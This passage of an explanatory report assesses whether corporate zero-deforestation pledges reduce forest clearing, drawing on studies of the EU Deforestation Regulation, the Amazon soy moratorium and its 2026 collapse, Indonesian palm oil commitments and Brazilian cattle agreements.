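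Companies can also redefine a pledge, as the Consumer Goods Forum did when it restated a goal for forests as a goal for supply chains. Global Canopy reported in 2025 that some companies had removed commitments without explanation. Nike committed in 2024 to protect priority forests and buy certified packaging, then dropped pulp and paper from its public sustainability reporting the following year. Some commitments depend on a scheme that can end, as did the Amazon soy moratorium, which 27 Forest 500 companies had cited in theirs.

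In 2021 the Brazilian meatpacker JBS committed to net-zero emissions by 2040 and to ending illegal Amazon deforestation in its supply chain by 2025. In January 2025 its chief sustainability officer, Jason Weller, said of the net-zero goal: "It was never a promise that JBS was going to make this happen." He was talking about emissions, but the defence would work at least as well for many forest pledges, because a company that promised only to "help achieve" a goal can say it never guaranteed the result.

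Few companies have openly retreated from their commitments. Global Canopy found that between its last two assessments, 14 companies weakened or dropped a commitment or left a certification scheme. They make up 3% of the 500 companies assessed, or 4% of the 332 with a commitment. Nine of the 14 were left with no commitment, yet the number of companies without one stayed at 168. After allowing for changes in the list of companies, this implies that about 11 companies that previously had no commitment published one.

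These figures leave out the much more common case of a company that keeps its pledge on its website but does little about it. Nestlé at least admitted in 2019 that it would miss its goal, which gave people a public record for judging its next one.

### The European Union's deforestation law

The EU Deforestation Regulation makes part of what companies had promised a legal duty. A company that sells covered goods in the EU or exports them from it must trace them to where they were produced and show that they are legal and deforestation-free. The maximum fine is at least 4% of the company's EU turnover. The law was due to apply from the end of 2024, but the EU postponed it twice, by a year each time.

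The EU Deforestation Regulation is now due to apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026 and to most micro and small ones from 30 June 2027 (Mercer, *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test*, 2026). In July, the European Commission was still settling details of which products the regulation covers (EUbusiness, *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation*, 2026).

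Companies began preparing before the law took effect. Global Canopy found that 68 of its 500 companies cited the regulation in public documents about their work on deforestation, and 45 gave it as a reason for tracing their supplies. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of companies that disclosed no way of tracing any commodity fell from 58% to 53%. Tracing became more common for every commodity except beef, where it stayed at 30%.

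Global Canopy, which campaigns for the law, concludes that the prospect of regulation drives companies to act. The companies' own statements support this, but the general trend is weaker evidence. The share of companies with tracing systems rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points across the nine commodities. The share promising to avoid converting other ecosystems, which the law does not require, rose almost as much, by 2.8 points. Either companies went beyond the law once they had started preparing for it, or something else was improving their policies and reporting at the same time.

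The delays probably reduced the law's effect. Experts quoted in Mongabay's *EUDR is starting to steer company actions despite slow progress* (2026) argued that legal uncertainty discourages companies from setting up the checks the law requires. Companies that invested early bore the cost, while slower rivals gained two more years to sell untraced goods. There is no comparison group to show how much more companies would have done if the law had started on time.

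The law also applies only to the European market. Domino's Pizza, for instance, said it aimed to apply its policy in its European markets and have its business partners there comply by the end of December 2025, when the law was then due to start. Suppliers with recently cleared land can still look for buyers elsewhere.

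## Why did the Amazon soy moratorium work, and why did it end?

Unlike the broader forest pledges, the Amazon soy moratorium gave traders a list of farms whose soy they could not buy. The evidence that it changed behaviour is stronger than for most corporate pledges. It lasted from July 2006 until January 2026, when the main traders left to keep their tax benefits in Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-growing state.

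### From a boycott threat to a list of farms

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of Amazon deforestation. Soy farmers had expanded into more than 1,600 square kilometres of recently cleared forest in the previous year, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Success in the Amazon*. Greenpeace's campaign nearly set off a widespread boycott of Amazon soy, especially in Europe, as Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues (2026) recount in *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon at risk*. A boycott would have hurt every trader in the region, including any whose suppliers had cleared nothing, so the traders had a shared reason to act, and they announced the moratorium in July.

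The companies behind the announcement bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon, so a farmer they dropped had few other buyers. A working group of traders, government agencies and environmental organisations ran the pact. Greenpeace, WWF and The Nature Conservancy took part, which made it hard for the traders to loosen the rules unnoticed.

The group followed the same routine each year, as Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues describe in *Brazil’s Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (2020):

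1. It commissioned maps of the soy growing in the Amazon biome, the natural region of the rainforest.
2. In municipalities with a lot of soy, usually more than 5,000 hectares, analysts compared new soy fields with the government's satellite maps of deforestation. This revealed any soy on land cleared after July 2008.
3. They matched those fields to farms, using Brazil's rural property registry and field visits.
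4. The group put the farms that had broken the rules on a list.
5. Traders checked the list before buying and refused soy from the farms on it. Auditors then checked the traders' purchases.

A farm went on the list if it had cleared more than 25 hectares and planted soy there. In the 2022/23 season the list covered about 2,000 farms, or 5% of those growing soy in the biome. The rule applied to the whole property, so a farmer with 1,000 hectares of old soy fields who cleared 30 more for soy risked losing the main buyers for all 1,030. Farmers on the list could still sell to cooperatives or smaller traders, but usually at a lower price.

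The moratorium also affected people who grew no soy. Ranchers on the frontier could often clear forest for pasture and later sell the land to a soy farmer. Under the moratorium, farmers could never sell soy grown on newly cleared pasture to the main traders, so they would pay less for the land and ranchers had less reason to clear it.

Farmers could comply fairly cheaply because they had other land to plant. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of suitable land had been cleared before the 2008 cut-off date. Farmers expanded onto this land, and the area planted with soy in the Amazon more than tripled. In 2006, 30% of soy expansion in the biome replaced forest, compared with only 4% of the roughly 6 million hectares added later.

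Compliance was therefore very high. By the time of the 2020 study, the working group had found 64,316 hectares of soy that violated the pact, or 1.4% of all soy grown in the biome. By 2022 the share had risen to about 3%. Some increase was likely even with good enforcement, because a field cleared after 2008 violated the pact for as long as someone grew soy on it.

### How much forest the pact saved

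Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, but the moratorium was only one possible cause. The government also fined more landowners and created new reserves in those years, and crop prices fell in the late 2000s.

Heilmayr and colleagues took advantage of the moratorium's limited scope. It applied to soy in the Amazon biome but not in the neighbouring Cerrado, and it mainly affected land with the right soil and climate for the crop. They placed a grid of points two kilometres apart over both regions, within 300 kilometres of the frontier, and used satellite data to see whether and when each point lost its forest between 2002 and 2016.

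Their method, called triple differences, adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences. Suppose that "soy land" is forest on land suitable for soy, "other land" is the remaining forest, and each change is the deforestation rate after the pact minus the rate before it:

effect = (change on Amazon soy land − change on Amazon other land) − (change on Cerrado soy land − change on Cerrado other land)

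The first bracket removes anything that affected the whole Amazon, such as an increase in policing. The second removes anything that affected soy land in both regions, such as a drop in soy prices.

| Comparison after 2006 | Difference in yearly deforestation rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Soy land against other land, in the Amazon | −0.98 |
| Soy land against other land, in the Cerrado | −0.42 |
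| Amazon against Cerrado, on soy land | −0.70 |
| Amazon against Cerrado, on other land | −0.13 (could be chance) |
| Full triple-differences estimate | −0.66 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives −0.56. The full estimate is slightly larger because it comes from a single model that includes all the points and several other factors.

Soy land in the Cerrado also improved relative to its surroundings (second row), although the moratorium did not apply there. A researcher who looked only at the Amazon would have wrongly credited the moratorium with the whole 0.98 points.

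A reduction of 0.66 percentage points a year adds up to about 18,000 square kilometres of avoided deforestation between 2006 and 2016, with a margin of error of 9,000 square kilometres either way. In the soy-suitable forest of the study area, deforestation was 35% lower than it would have been without the moratorium. That percentage does not apply to the Amazon as a whole.

Even on soy-suitable land, the moratorium accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in the deforestation rate between 2002 and 2016. It also could not stop clearing for purposes other than soy. Total deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon more than doubled between 2012 and 2019, from 4,500 to 9,800 square kilometres a year, while traders were still keeping their promise.

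### Separating the pact from government enforcement

The Brazilian government began a major plan against deforestation in 2004, two years before the moratorium. Many of its measures applied to the Legal Amazon, an administrative area that includes the rainforest and part of the Cerrado. The moratorium covered only the rainforest. Heilmayr and colleagues took their main comparison group from the Cerrado inside the Legal Amazon, so many of the same government policies applied to forest in both areas.

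The pact's estimated effect remained when the researchers also accounted for policies that applied unevenly, including limits on bank credit for farmers who broke forest law and a government blacklist of municipalities with heavy deforestation. Deforestation rates in the groups had followed similar trends before 2006, and the researchers identified no other policy that began at about the same time and affected only soy land in the Amazon biome.

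A study by the Brazilian Institute of Competition and Innovation reached the opposite conclusion, according to Repórter Brasil (2026). An agribusiness organisation used the study in the Supreme Court case to argue that the pact had not reduced deforestation. Experts interviewed by Repórter Brasil said the study's method was flawed.

However, the 2020 results do not support calling the moratorium a purely private success. In a separate analysis of forest suitable for soy, Heilmayr and colleagues compared places by whether the working group monitored them and whether the property was in the government's registry.

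| Conditions | Change in yearly deforestation rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pact alone | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| Registration alone, outside the pact | −0.05 (could be chance) |
| Pact and monitoring | −1.14 |
| Pact and registration | −1.15 |
| Pact, monitoring and registration | −1.53 |

The promise had no detectable effect where nobody could check compliance or identify the landowner. Some of the differences may have other causes, since the working group chose to monitor places with a lot of soy and landowners had some choice about when to register. But the results fit how the system worked, because a trader can refuse soy from an offending farm only if it knows which farm that is. The companies depended on satellite monitoring and property records that the government had already paid for.

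### Did the clearing move elsewhere?

Besides sending soy farmers elsewhere, the moratorium could have pushed soy onto pasture and sent ranchers into the forest. Heilmayr and colleagues looked for several kinds of leakage:

- Soy-suitable land in the Cerrado near the Amazon boundary did not lose forest faster than similar land farther away.
- Clearing for purposes other than soy did not rise significantly in the Amazon or the nearby Cerrado, relative to more distant areas.
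- Deforestation did not rise in the parts of the Amazon that the working group left unmonitored, compared with the Cerrado.
- Soy farmers in the Amazon did not clear significantly more land for other uses than soy farmers in the Cerrado did.

Separate agreements by meatpackers may have helped prevent ranchers from clearing more forest. The tests are good evidence that nearby leakage did not cancel the pact's effect, but they cannot detect all leakage. Traders might have bought more soy from distant parts of the Cerrado or from other countries, and a study of one frontier would miss most of that. Rausch and colleagues acknowledged evidence that some of the pressure may have moved to regions such as the Cerrado. The figure of 18,000 square kilometres is therefore an estimate for the Amazon alone, and the worldwide saving could be smaller.

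### Soy in the Cerrado

Traders never extended the joint pact to the Cerrado. Some made their own promises about the region, but these covered less than half of its soy exports when Heilmayr and colleagues wrote. The table shows deforestation rates on soy-suitable land, with the later Cerrado figures calculated from the gaps Heilmayr and colleagues reported.

| Region | Yearly rate before the pact | Yearly rate, 2006–2016 | Fall |
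|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon biome | 3.2% | 1.1% | 66% |
| Cerrado inside the Legal Amazon | 2.7% | About 1.3% | About 50% |
| Cerrado outside the Legal Amazon | 2.8% | About 2.0% | About 29% |

Deforestation fell most where both the moratorium and the government's Amazon policies applied, and least where neither did. The middle row shows that rates could fall by half without the moratorium.

Coverage probably explains part of the difference between the Amazon and the Cerrado. But the Cerrado also had no shared list of farms and no common cut-off date, and many of the individual promises came late in this period or after it. The comparison therefore cannot show how much a pact with 90% coverage would have achieved in the Cerrado.

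### The farmers' case against the pact

Brazil's Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to preserve 80% of their property and lets them clear the rest. The moratorium made no exception for legal clearing. Someone with 1,000 hectares of forest could legally clear 200, but none of the signatories would buy soy grown on the cleared land. A neighbour who had cleared the same area before the cut-off date could sell to all of them. The moratorium therefore favoured those who had cleared their forest early, and it did not require foreign buyers to pay anyone for keeping forest standing.

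Farmers also objected to who had made the rule. Companies that bought nearly the whole crop had agreed on a standard stricter than the one Brazil's legislature had passed, and a farmer could not avoid it by choosing another large buyer. Some producers called this a cartel. The Mato Grosso soy growers' association, Aprosoja-MT, estimated that farming the land in dispute would generate 32.5 billion reais of soy and corn, according to Valor International's *Soy Moratorium creates impasse for exporters* (2024). It said that towns such as Gaúcha do Norte and Itanhangá faced economic stagnation. (The estimate is for the value of the crops, before the cost of growing them.)

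Supporters replied that the pact mostly blocked people who had broken the law. A study commissioned by the traders' association Abiove found that almost 98% of the blocked farms in Mato Grosso had cleared land illegally, Mano reported for Reuters. That is strong evidence against the claim that the list was full of law-abiding farmers, but it leaves out landowners who never cleared the 20% of their land that the law let them clear because they knew they couldn't sell the soy.

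*The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, a draft paper by Rausch and colleagues, estimates that owners had legally cleared about 739,000 hectares of soy-suitable land since 2008 that they could not use to supply the signatories. Its figures put less than 3% of that land on farms that already grew soy. Those farms had only about 60,000 hectares of forest left that they could legally clear, but they had 1.7 million hectares of eligible land on which they could expand without clearing anything.

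The 60,000 figure may be too low. Rajão and colleagues counted 835,000 hectares of surplus forest on soy properties that owners might get permission to clear, though they included every property with more than one hectare of soy, and some of that forest may be on land that does not suit soy. Rausch and colleagues looked at all private properties and found 9.1 million hectares of soy-suitable forest that owners could still clear legally. They present this as forest at risk, but it also measures how much lawful clearing the pact discouraged.

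Average soy prices were about the same in the areas covered by the moratorium as in nearby areas outside it, so the traders probably did not use the pact to pay farmers less in general. Farms on the list could still have received lower prices that don't show up in the average. The farmers' complaint is stronger in principle than on cost, because the pact did restrict what landowners could profitably do within the law, but most established soy growers seem to have lost little. The people who lost most were those hoping to turn forest into new soy land, including some who would have broken no law.

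### How the pact ended

Farm groups eventually found an effective way to pressure the traders. In late 2024 Mato Grosso passed a law ending incentives for companies in the moratorium, as ABC News' *Brazilian state law overturns soy moratorium that helped curb Amazon deforestation* reported. The law, whose text a Supreme Court justice reproduced in STF's *ADI 7774 MC / MT* (2025), denies tax benefits and public land to companies that join such agreements. Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão also passed similar laws, according to Valor International.

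Grain traders had a lot of money at stake. Mato Grosso's state auditors found that the traders had received tax incentives worth about 4.7 billion reais between 2019 and 2024, according to The Star's *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact* (2025). ADM and Bunge each received about 1.5 billion, an average of 250 million reais a year. The traders could hardly leave the state, because it grew about 51 million tonnes of soy in 2025, more than Argentina.

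Political parties challenged the law in the Supreme Court, and Justice Flávio Dino at first suspended it. In April 2025 he partly reversed his decision and allowed the ban on benefits to take effect on 1 January 2026. According to Justice Edson Fachin's account in STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025), Dino reasoned that a state need not grant new tax benefits to companies that demand more than the law requires.

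Brazil's competition authority, CADE, was meanwhile investigating whether the traders had acted as a cartel. In September 2025 it ordered the moratorium suspended from the same date, 1 January, according to the encyclopedia article *Amazon Soy Moratorium*. In November, however, Dino's ruling in STF's *ADI 7774 TPI / MT* (2025) froze all court and administrative cases about the pact, including CADE's. The ban on tax benefits was still due to begin.

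Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026) reported that the governor of Mato Grosso announced on 5 January 2026 that Abiove and major traders were leaving the moratorium. Environmental groups responded in Greenpeace's *Comunicado conjunto das organizações da sociedade civil sobre a Moratória da Soja* (2026) that no law had obliged the companies to leave and that they had traded forest for financial benefit. The timing supports this, since CADE's case was frozen when the companies left. Sources also told Reuters that the firms wanted to protect themselves from the tax law. The risk of future cartel penalties or damages claims may also have influenced them, but the tax loss was immediate and certain.

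The features that made the pact effective also made it vulnerable. Because a handful of companies could change the behaviour of thousands of farmers, a state that wanted to end the pact needed to pressure only those companies. The traders' agreement to use a single list kept enforcement cheap and consistent, but it also led to the accusation that they were a cartel.

The Supreme Court gave its final ruling on 12 August 2026. Six justices held that the moratorium was constitutional, and the court ordered CADE to close its cases (Richter, 2026, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*). Three others thought CADE should decide whether the pact was lawful. But the court upheld the restrictions on tax benefits and public land in Mato Grosso and Rondônia. Dino argued that companies may choose whose soy they buy and states may choose whom they subsidise (Macia, 2026, *STF valida moratória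 da soja, mas mantém restrições*). Fachin would have struck down the restrictions because he thought states should not use taxes to penalise stronger environmental protection. The ruling lets states withdraw benefits only from the following year or after 90 days, depending on the case.

Traders may therefore revive the pact, but they would lose the tax benefits. Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense, as Sá Pessoa (2026) noted in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*. Aprosoja-MT promised to fight any future agreement that imposes the same restrictions.

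Most of the departing companies still have their own deforestation commitments, but they no longer have a joint system for carrying them out. The industry has proposed stronger enforcement of the Forest Code instead. One scheme, the Green Grains Protocol, has companies check their suppliers for illegal clearing and hire auditors to review a sample of purchases. It operates only in the state of Pará so far, and it would let farmers sell soy grown on legally cleared forest land. Rausch and colleagues would prefer a public list of properties with no deforestation since 2008, which a 2023 decree already authorises the environment ministry to publish.

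### The forecast and the first months without the pact

Rausch and colleagues predict that the end of the moratorium will cause 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of 0.67 million. That is about 17% of the area cleared in the Brazilian Amazon over the past decade. Their draft shows the calculation. It starts with 23.6 million hectares of soy-suitable vegetation near the frontier, which had recently been disappearing at about 0.64% a year. They assume that this rate would continue under the pact. Without the pact, they add the full 0.66 points from the 2020 study:

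yearly loss without the pact = 0.64% + 0.66% = 1.30%

By the end of 2035 the area would lose about 3.0 million hectares instead of 1.6 million, a forecast increase of 1.4 million.

The forecast depends heavily on adding the pact's effect as a fixed 0.66 percentage points. The 2020 study measured that effect in a decade when deforestation was much faster, and it was then about a third of the deforestation that would have happened without the pact. Adding it to today's lower rate doubles deforestation. If the pact had instead still been preventing 35% of deforestation, the rate without it would be about 0.98%, and the extra loss over ten years would be about 750,000 hectares, roughly half the forecast. The published margin of error does not seem to include this choice, since it is proportionally the same as the margin in the 2020 study.

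The forecast also assumes that the pact's whole effect disappears at once, though companies' remaining commitments and pressure from European buyers could preserve some of it. On the other hand, it leaves out the growth of biofuel production in the Amazon, which could increase demand for cropland. Two of the paper's authors work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which sat on the working group and took part in the court case, and WWF-Switzerland helped fund the research. These ties are a reason to examine the forecast's assumptions, but the paper states those assumptions openly enough for others to test.

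So far there is no sign of a surge. Sá Pessoa reported in August 2026 that Amazon deforestation had fallen to its lowest levels in a decade under President Lula. Cristiane Mazzetti of Greenpeace Brazil, who co-wrote the forecast, welcomed the past year's decline but warned that the state laws could reverse it, according to NovoEste's *Decisão do STF sobre leis que limitam incentivos da soja preocupa ONGs* (2026).

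These totals do not yet contradict the forecast. It implies about 150,000 extra hectares of clearing in 2026, which stronger government enforcement could offset, and the traders had been out of the pact for only seven months. Landowners also need time to conclude that they can sell soy grown on newly cleared land. A better early test would be whether deforestation on soy-suitable land in the Amazon starts to rise relative to other land there and to the Cerrado, the same comparison that showed the pact's effect.

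## Did pledges on palm oil and cattle reduce forest clearing?

Companies that deal in Indonesian palm oil have largely kept their deforestation pledges, but clearing fell just as much on plantations the pledges didn't cover. In the Brazilian Amazon, the largest meatpacker stopped buying from most ranches with recent clearing, but researchers disagree about whether this saved much forest. Both industries are harder to police than soy because palm fruit and cattle often pass through several suppliers before they reach the companies that made the pledges.

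### Palm oil: the same fall with and without a pledge

Growers have to get palm fruit to a mill within a day or two of harvest, before it spoils. The mills press it into crude oil and sell the oil to refineries, most of which belong to a few large companies. The main wave of zero-deforestation commitments came between 2013 and 2016, and companies needed until about 2018 to put them fully into practice.

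Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, tested whether the pledges reduced clearing. They collected data on 2,644 plantations, 1,222 mills and the 190 company groups that own the mills. They used satellite data to measure how much of its remaining forest each plantation lost to industrial oil palm every year, and difference-in-differences to compare 2001–2012, before the pledges, with 2018–2020.

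The researchers could connect only 56% of the plantations to a mill, and they excluded plantations that had no forest to lose. Their main comparison therefore covers 492 plantations, grouped by whether the mill's owner had a pledge.

| Mill owner | Plantations | Forest cleared per year, 2001–2012 | Forest cleared per year, 2018–2020 | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a pledge | 328 | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.63 |
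| Has no pledge | 164 | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.50 |

The estimated effect of the pledges is the difference between the two changes:

−6.63 − (−6.50) = −0.13 percentage points a year

Clearing fell by 6.63 percentage points on the plantations with a pledge and by 6.50 points on the others, which are declines of 93% and 91%. (The published difference is −0.12 rather than −0.13 because the researchers rounded only at the end.) *Declines in deforestation aren't driven by corporate sustainability pledges* (Tasoff, 2026), a university press release, gives the falls as 6.63% and 6.50%, which makes them sound much smaller than they were.

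The estimate has a standard error of 0.67, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to +1.2 percentage points. Even at the end of that range most favourable to the pledges, they would account for only about a fifth of the fall in clearing, so they cannot be the main reason for it.

The study is much weaker evidence that the pledges had no effect. If clearing on the pledged plantations had fallen by the same 6.50 points as on the others, it would have ended at 0.60% a year. Even if the pledges had then eliminated all the remaining clearing, the estimated effect would have been −0.60 points, which is well within the margin of error and so hard to distinguish from no effect.

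Compliance was high. Only about 3% of the pledged plantations were still losing more than 1% of their original forest a year, and all of them together cleared about 7,000 hectares in three years.

The researchers also sorted plantations by the pledges of the refineries that bought their oil. This time clearing fell slightly less with a pledge (8.00 points) than without one (8.50 points), a difference that could easily be chance. The result deserves little weight, because only 27 plantations were in the group without a pledge and the two groups had followed different trends before 2013. A link between a refining company and a mill also had only a 47% chance of lasting from one year to the next, so some plantations in the group without a pledge had probably supplied a committed refinery a few years earlier.

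Stigler and colleagues offer three reasons for the general decline. First, most of the accessible forest had gone. By 2012 it covered on average only 11% of the land on pledged plantations and 10% on the others. Second, palm oil was much cheaper in 2018–2020 than before 2013, which made new planting less profitable. Third, the government stopped issuing permits for new plantations in primary forest and on peat in 2011, and banned clearing on deep peat in 2016. Other researchers doubt that the 2011 halt on permits achieved much.

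### Why an earlier study seemed to show the opposite

Four years earlier, the evidence had looked better for the companies. Trase, a research initiative that maps commodity supply chains, calculated the "deforestation risk" of palm oil exports in 2018–2020. In *Indonesia makes progress towards zero palm oil deforestation*, Trase reported that a tonne from an exporter with a pledge carried 70% of the risk of a comparable tonne from other exporters. Robert Heilmayr, who led that research and also worked on the 2026 study, called it "the first clear evidence" of a link between pledges and lower risk.

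The two findings are compatible because they are based on different measures. According to the notes to SEI's *Palm oil deforestation falls in Indonesia* (2022), deforestation risk measures total past clearing on the land where palms now produce fruit. It therefore depends partly on decisions that growers made long before the pledges.

Suppose one exporter buys 1,000 tonnes from plantations that replaced 7 hectares of forest in 2010. Its competitor buys 1,000 tonnes from plantations that replaced 10 hectares that year, and neither group of growers has cleared any forest since. If the first exporter makes a pledge in 2014, it can later report a deforestation risk 30% lower than its competitor's, although the pledge prevented no clearing. An exporter can also lower its figure by switching to suppliers that cleared less forest, even if total clearing stays the same.

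The gap disappeared when Trase compared current clearing. Its 2024 update, *Indonesian palm oil exports and deforestation*, puts clearing in 2021–2022 at 0.27 hectares per 1,000 tonnes for exporters with pledges and 0.23 for those without. Both figures are far below the industry's 8.7 hectares in 2012. This result agrees with the 2026 study and is more relevant than the 70% figure to whether the pledges are preventing clearing now.

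A pledge was also a poor guide to an individual company's record. KPN Corp, Astra Agro Lestari and Citra Borneo Indah were among the fastest-growing exporters in the 2022 data. All three had pledges, but their exports carried on average 1.7 times as much deforestation risk per tonne as other exports, and none had published a list of the mills it bought from in 2020.

### Two reasons the pledges might matter more than this

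Companies give up little profit by promising not to clear forest when clearing is unprofitable. Stigler, the lead author of the 2026 study, argues that pledges could play "a truly additional protective role" when pressure on forests increases, so the researchers do not advise companies to drop them. Trase counted 2.4 million hectares of intact forest inside Indonesia's oil palm concessions, the public land that the government has allocated to plantation companies, so a future boom could do a lot of damage.

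The argument has had one partial test. Palm oil prices began to rise in 2021, and clearing for industrial plantations increased by 18% in 2022. Exporters with pledges did no better than the others in those two years. But clearing in 2022 was lower than in any other year since 2001 except 2021, so the pressure to clear forest was mild, and growers may need several years to respond to higher prices. The argument is plausible, but no palm oil data support it yet.

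The second possibility is that the pledges changed the behaviour of companies that never made one, which would make a comparison between the two groups misleading. A typical mill sells to about two refining companies a year. A grower whose mill belongs to a company without a pledge may still avoid clearing forest, because the next buyer might refuse the fruit. When the researchers classified plantations by their refinery customers instead of their mill owners, 86% of those they could classify were under a pledge. Many plantations in the "no pledge" group were therefore probably under some pressure from buyers with pledges.

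Stigler and colleagues repeated the analysis using only outsiders that had no pledge by either measure and got largely the same result. They also tried plantations with no known link to a committed company. Some of those comparisons showed a large effect, but the researchers did not trust them because the groups had already been on different trends before the pledges. These checks make the objection less likely but don't rule it out, because if campaigns and pledges had made the whole industry more cautious, no group of Indonesian plantations would be a clean comparison.

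### Farmers who have never heard of the pledge

The 2026 study covers large plantations, but smallholders produce about a third of Indonesia's palm oil. *Limited reach of zero-deforestation commitments to Indonesian oil palm smallholders* (Chandra, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,541 farm households in 73 villages on Sumatra. Of these households, 1,140 farmed independently and 401 belonged to cooperatives affiliated with a palm oil company.

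None of the independent farmers knew of the buyers' restrictions on clearing forest or planting on peat, but over a quarter of farmers in the cooperatives did. Most farmers sell through middlemen, and only four of the 38 middlemen interviewed had even partial knowledge of the pledges. Forty-two percent of farmers did not know which mill processed their fruit, so they could not have looked up its policy.

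Farmers also had little to gain by complying. Mills with pledges paid no more for fruit than other mills did, and the training they offered was about planting, pruning and spraying. Indonesia has more mills than its harvest requires, so a mill that turns a farmer away is likely to lose the fruit to a competitor.

Villages around the mills of committed companies lost an average of 2% of their forest a year between 2001 and 2020, compared with 3.5% in other villages, but the difference was not statistically significant. The villages near committed mills also started with less forest, which covered 19% of their land in 2000, compared with 36% in the others. After 2019, clearing near the committed mills rose slightly above the level in other villages. This simple comparison cannot establish cause, but a pledge is unlikely to change what farmers do if they have never heard of it.

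Some larger-scale clearing also continues. Growers cleared 31,073 hectares of Indonesian forest for palm oil in 2025, slightly more than the 30,956 hectares of 2024, according to satellite data from the mapping group TheTreeMap reported by Mongabay. This happened even though pledges covered most of the region's refining capacity.

High coverage at the refinery leaves several ways around a pledge:

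- Mills crush fruit from many suppliers together, after which nobody can separate the oil from newly cleared land. The campaign group Mighty Earth traced fruit from a plantation linked to deforestation to a mill more than 350 kilometres away by road, far outside the area that a mill's customers would normally monitor.
- Owners can hold plantations through several companies that look unrelated on paper. If buyers drop one for clearing forest, another can go on selling to them. TheTreeMap attributed about a third of the 2025 clearing to companies linked to a single family.
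- Most pledges cover only palm oil. A supplier can clear forest for timber or sugar cane and still sell palm oil to a committed buyer.

Aikman, who runs Mighty Earth's campaign, acknowledged that large-scale clearing had fallen over ten years and that buyers had suspended many suppliers. The suspensions show that some companies enforce their policies, but not how much forest survived as a result, since a suspended grower may sell to another mill.

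### The end of the joint palm oil pledge

These studies cover commitments by individual companies, but Indonesia's largest palm oil companies also signed a joint one, the Indonesia Palm Oil Pledge, in 2014. Innovation Forum's *Did the Indonesian Palm Oil Pledge fail or succeed* names Asian Agri, Cargill, Golden Agri-Resources and Wilmar as the first signatories. Musim Mas and Astra Agro Lestari joined later, which brought coverage to about 60% of the country's palm oil output. The members promised to clean up their own supply chains and to lobby for stricter forest laws.

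The government prohibited clearing in primary forest and on peat, and the pledge's signatories also ruled out clearing secondary forest and scrub that stored a lot of carbon. Jong (2016), in *Govt looks to disband zero-deforestation pledge*, reported that Gamal Nasir, the agriculture ministry's director general for plantations, objected to this stricter standard. Nasir said it violated the constitution, under which natural resources must serve the people's welfare, and asked, "Why do we want to be controlled by other countries?" A lawyer for the pledge replied that no law forbade anyone from setting a higher standard.

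The more serious threat came from the competition authority. In October 2015 it wrote that the pledge could work like a cartel, because small farmers would be unable to meet the standard and would lose their buyers. In April 2016 it declared that the companies could not carry out the agreement. (Brazil's soy traders would face a similar accusation years later.)

Executives from the six companies met in Singapore that May. According to a leaked transcript described in Mongabay's *Under government pressure palm oil giants disband green pledge* (2016), a competition lawyer told them they were "absolutely guilty", since any meeting of competitors outside a government-sponsored association could break the law. Five of the six voted to dissolve the pledge, and the sixth abstained because its representative could not reach head office. The companies would not confirm the transcript. Eco-Business'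 *Indonesian Palm Oil Pledge disbands* quotes their public explanation that recent government policies had "fulfilled the purpose" of the pledge.

The concern for small farmers was reasonable in principle, since they manage about 40% of Indonesia's oil palm plantations and often lack land titles. But one palm oil executive told Mongabay it was a pretext for protecting larger companies that wanted to keep expanding. The later smallholder survey found very little sign that committed mills were excluding farmers, though it also found little sign that they were enforcing their rules on farmers at all. Strict enforcement might therefore have done the harm the authority feared.

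After the breakup, each company kept its own policy and clearing was low, so the breakup did not cause an obvious surge. But it ended the companies' promise to press for tougher laws together, and any chance to learn whether a joint system would have achieved more than separate ones. We cannot compare the two using the 2026 study, because the joint pledge had ended before the period the study covers.

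### Cattle: two agreements in one year

The Brazilian meatpackers acted under pressure from both campaigners and federal prosecutors. In 2009 Greenpeace published a report linking them to Amazon deforestation, and prosecutors in the state of Pará sued ranchers who had cleared forest illegally and the slaughterhouses that bought from them. The prosecutors also threatened retailers with lawsuits to persuade them to boycott those slaughterhouses.

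*Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?* (Gibbs, Munger and colleagues, 2015) describes two kinds of agreement that followed. From July, individual meatpackers signed legally binding settlements with the prosecutors not to buy from ranches with illegal deforestation. In October the four largest, JBS, Marfrig, Minerva and Bertin, made a voluntary agreement with Greenpeace that ruled out all new clearing, legal or not. Only the Greenpeace agreement is a collective pledge in the usual sense. Both agreements required ranches to be in a public registry that maps property boundaries.

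Gibbs and colleagues studied four JBS slaughterhouses in southeastern Pará, which handled 30% of the state's slaughter and had signed both agreements. They collected records of 54,993 cattle purchases from October 2008 through 2013 and matched 79% of them to mapped properties. They then used government satellite maps to identify which ranches had recently lost forest.

Direct suppliers registered their ranches quickly after the Greenpeace agreement. When it was signed, only 2% of purchases came from registered ranches, although the state had made registration compulsory in 2006. That share rose to nearly 60% by early 2010 and 96% by the end of 2013. Of 56 JBS suppliers interviewed, 85% said they had registered in order to sell to the company. Ranches that supplied JBS after the agreements had typically registered about two years earlier than neighbours that did not. This is good evidence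 that the agreements caused the registrations, since the legal requirement alone had produced few.

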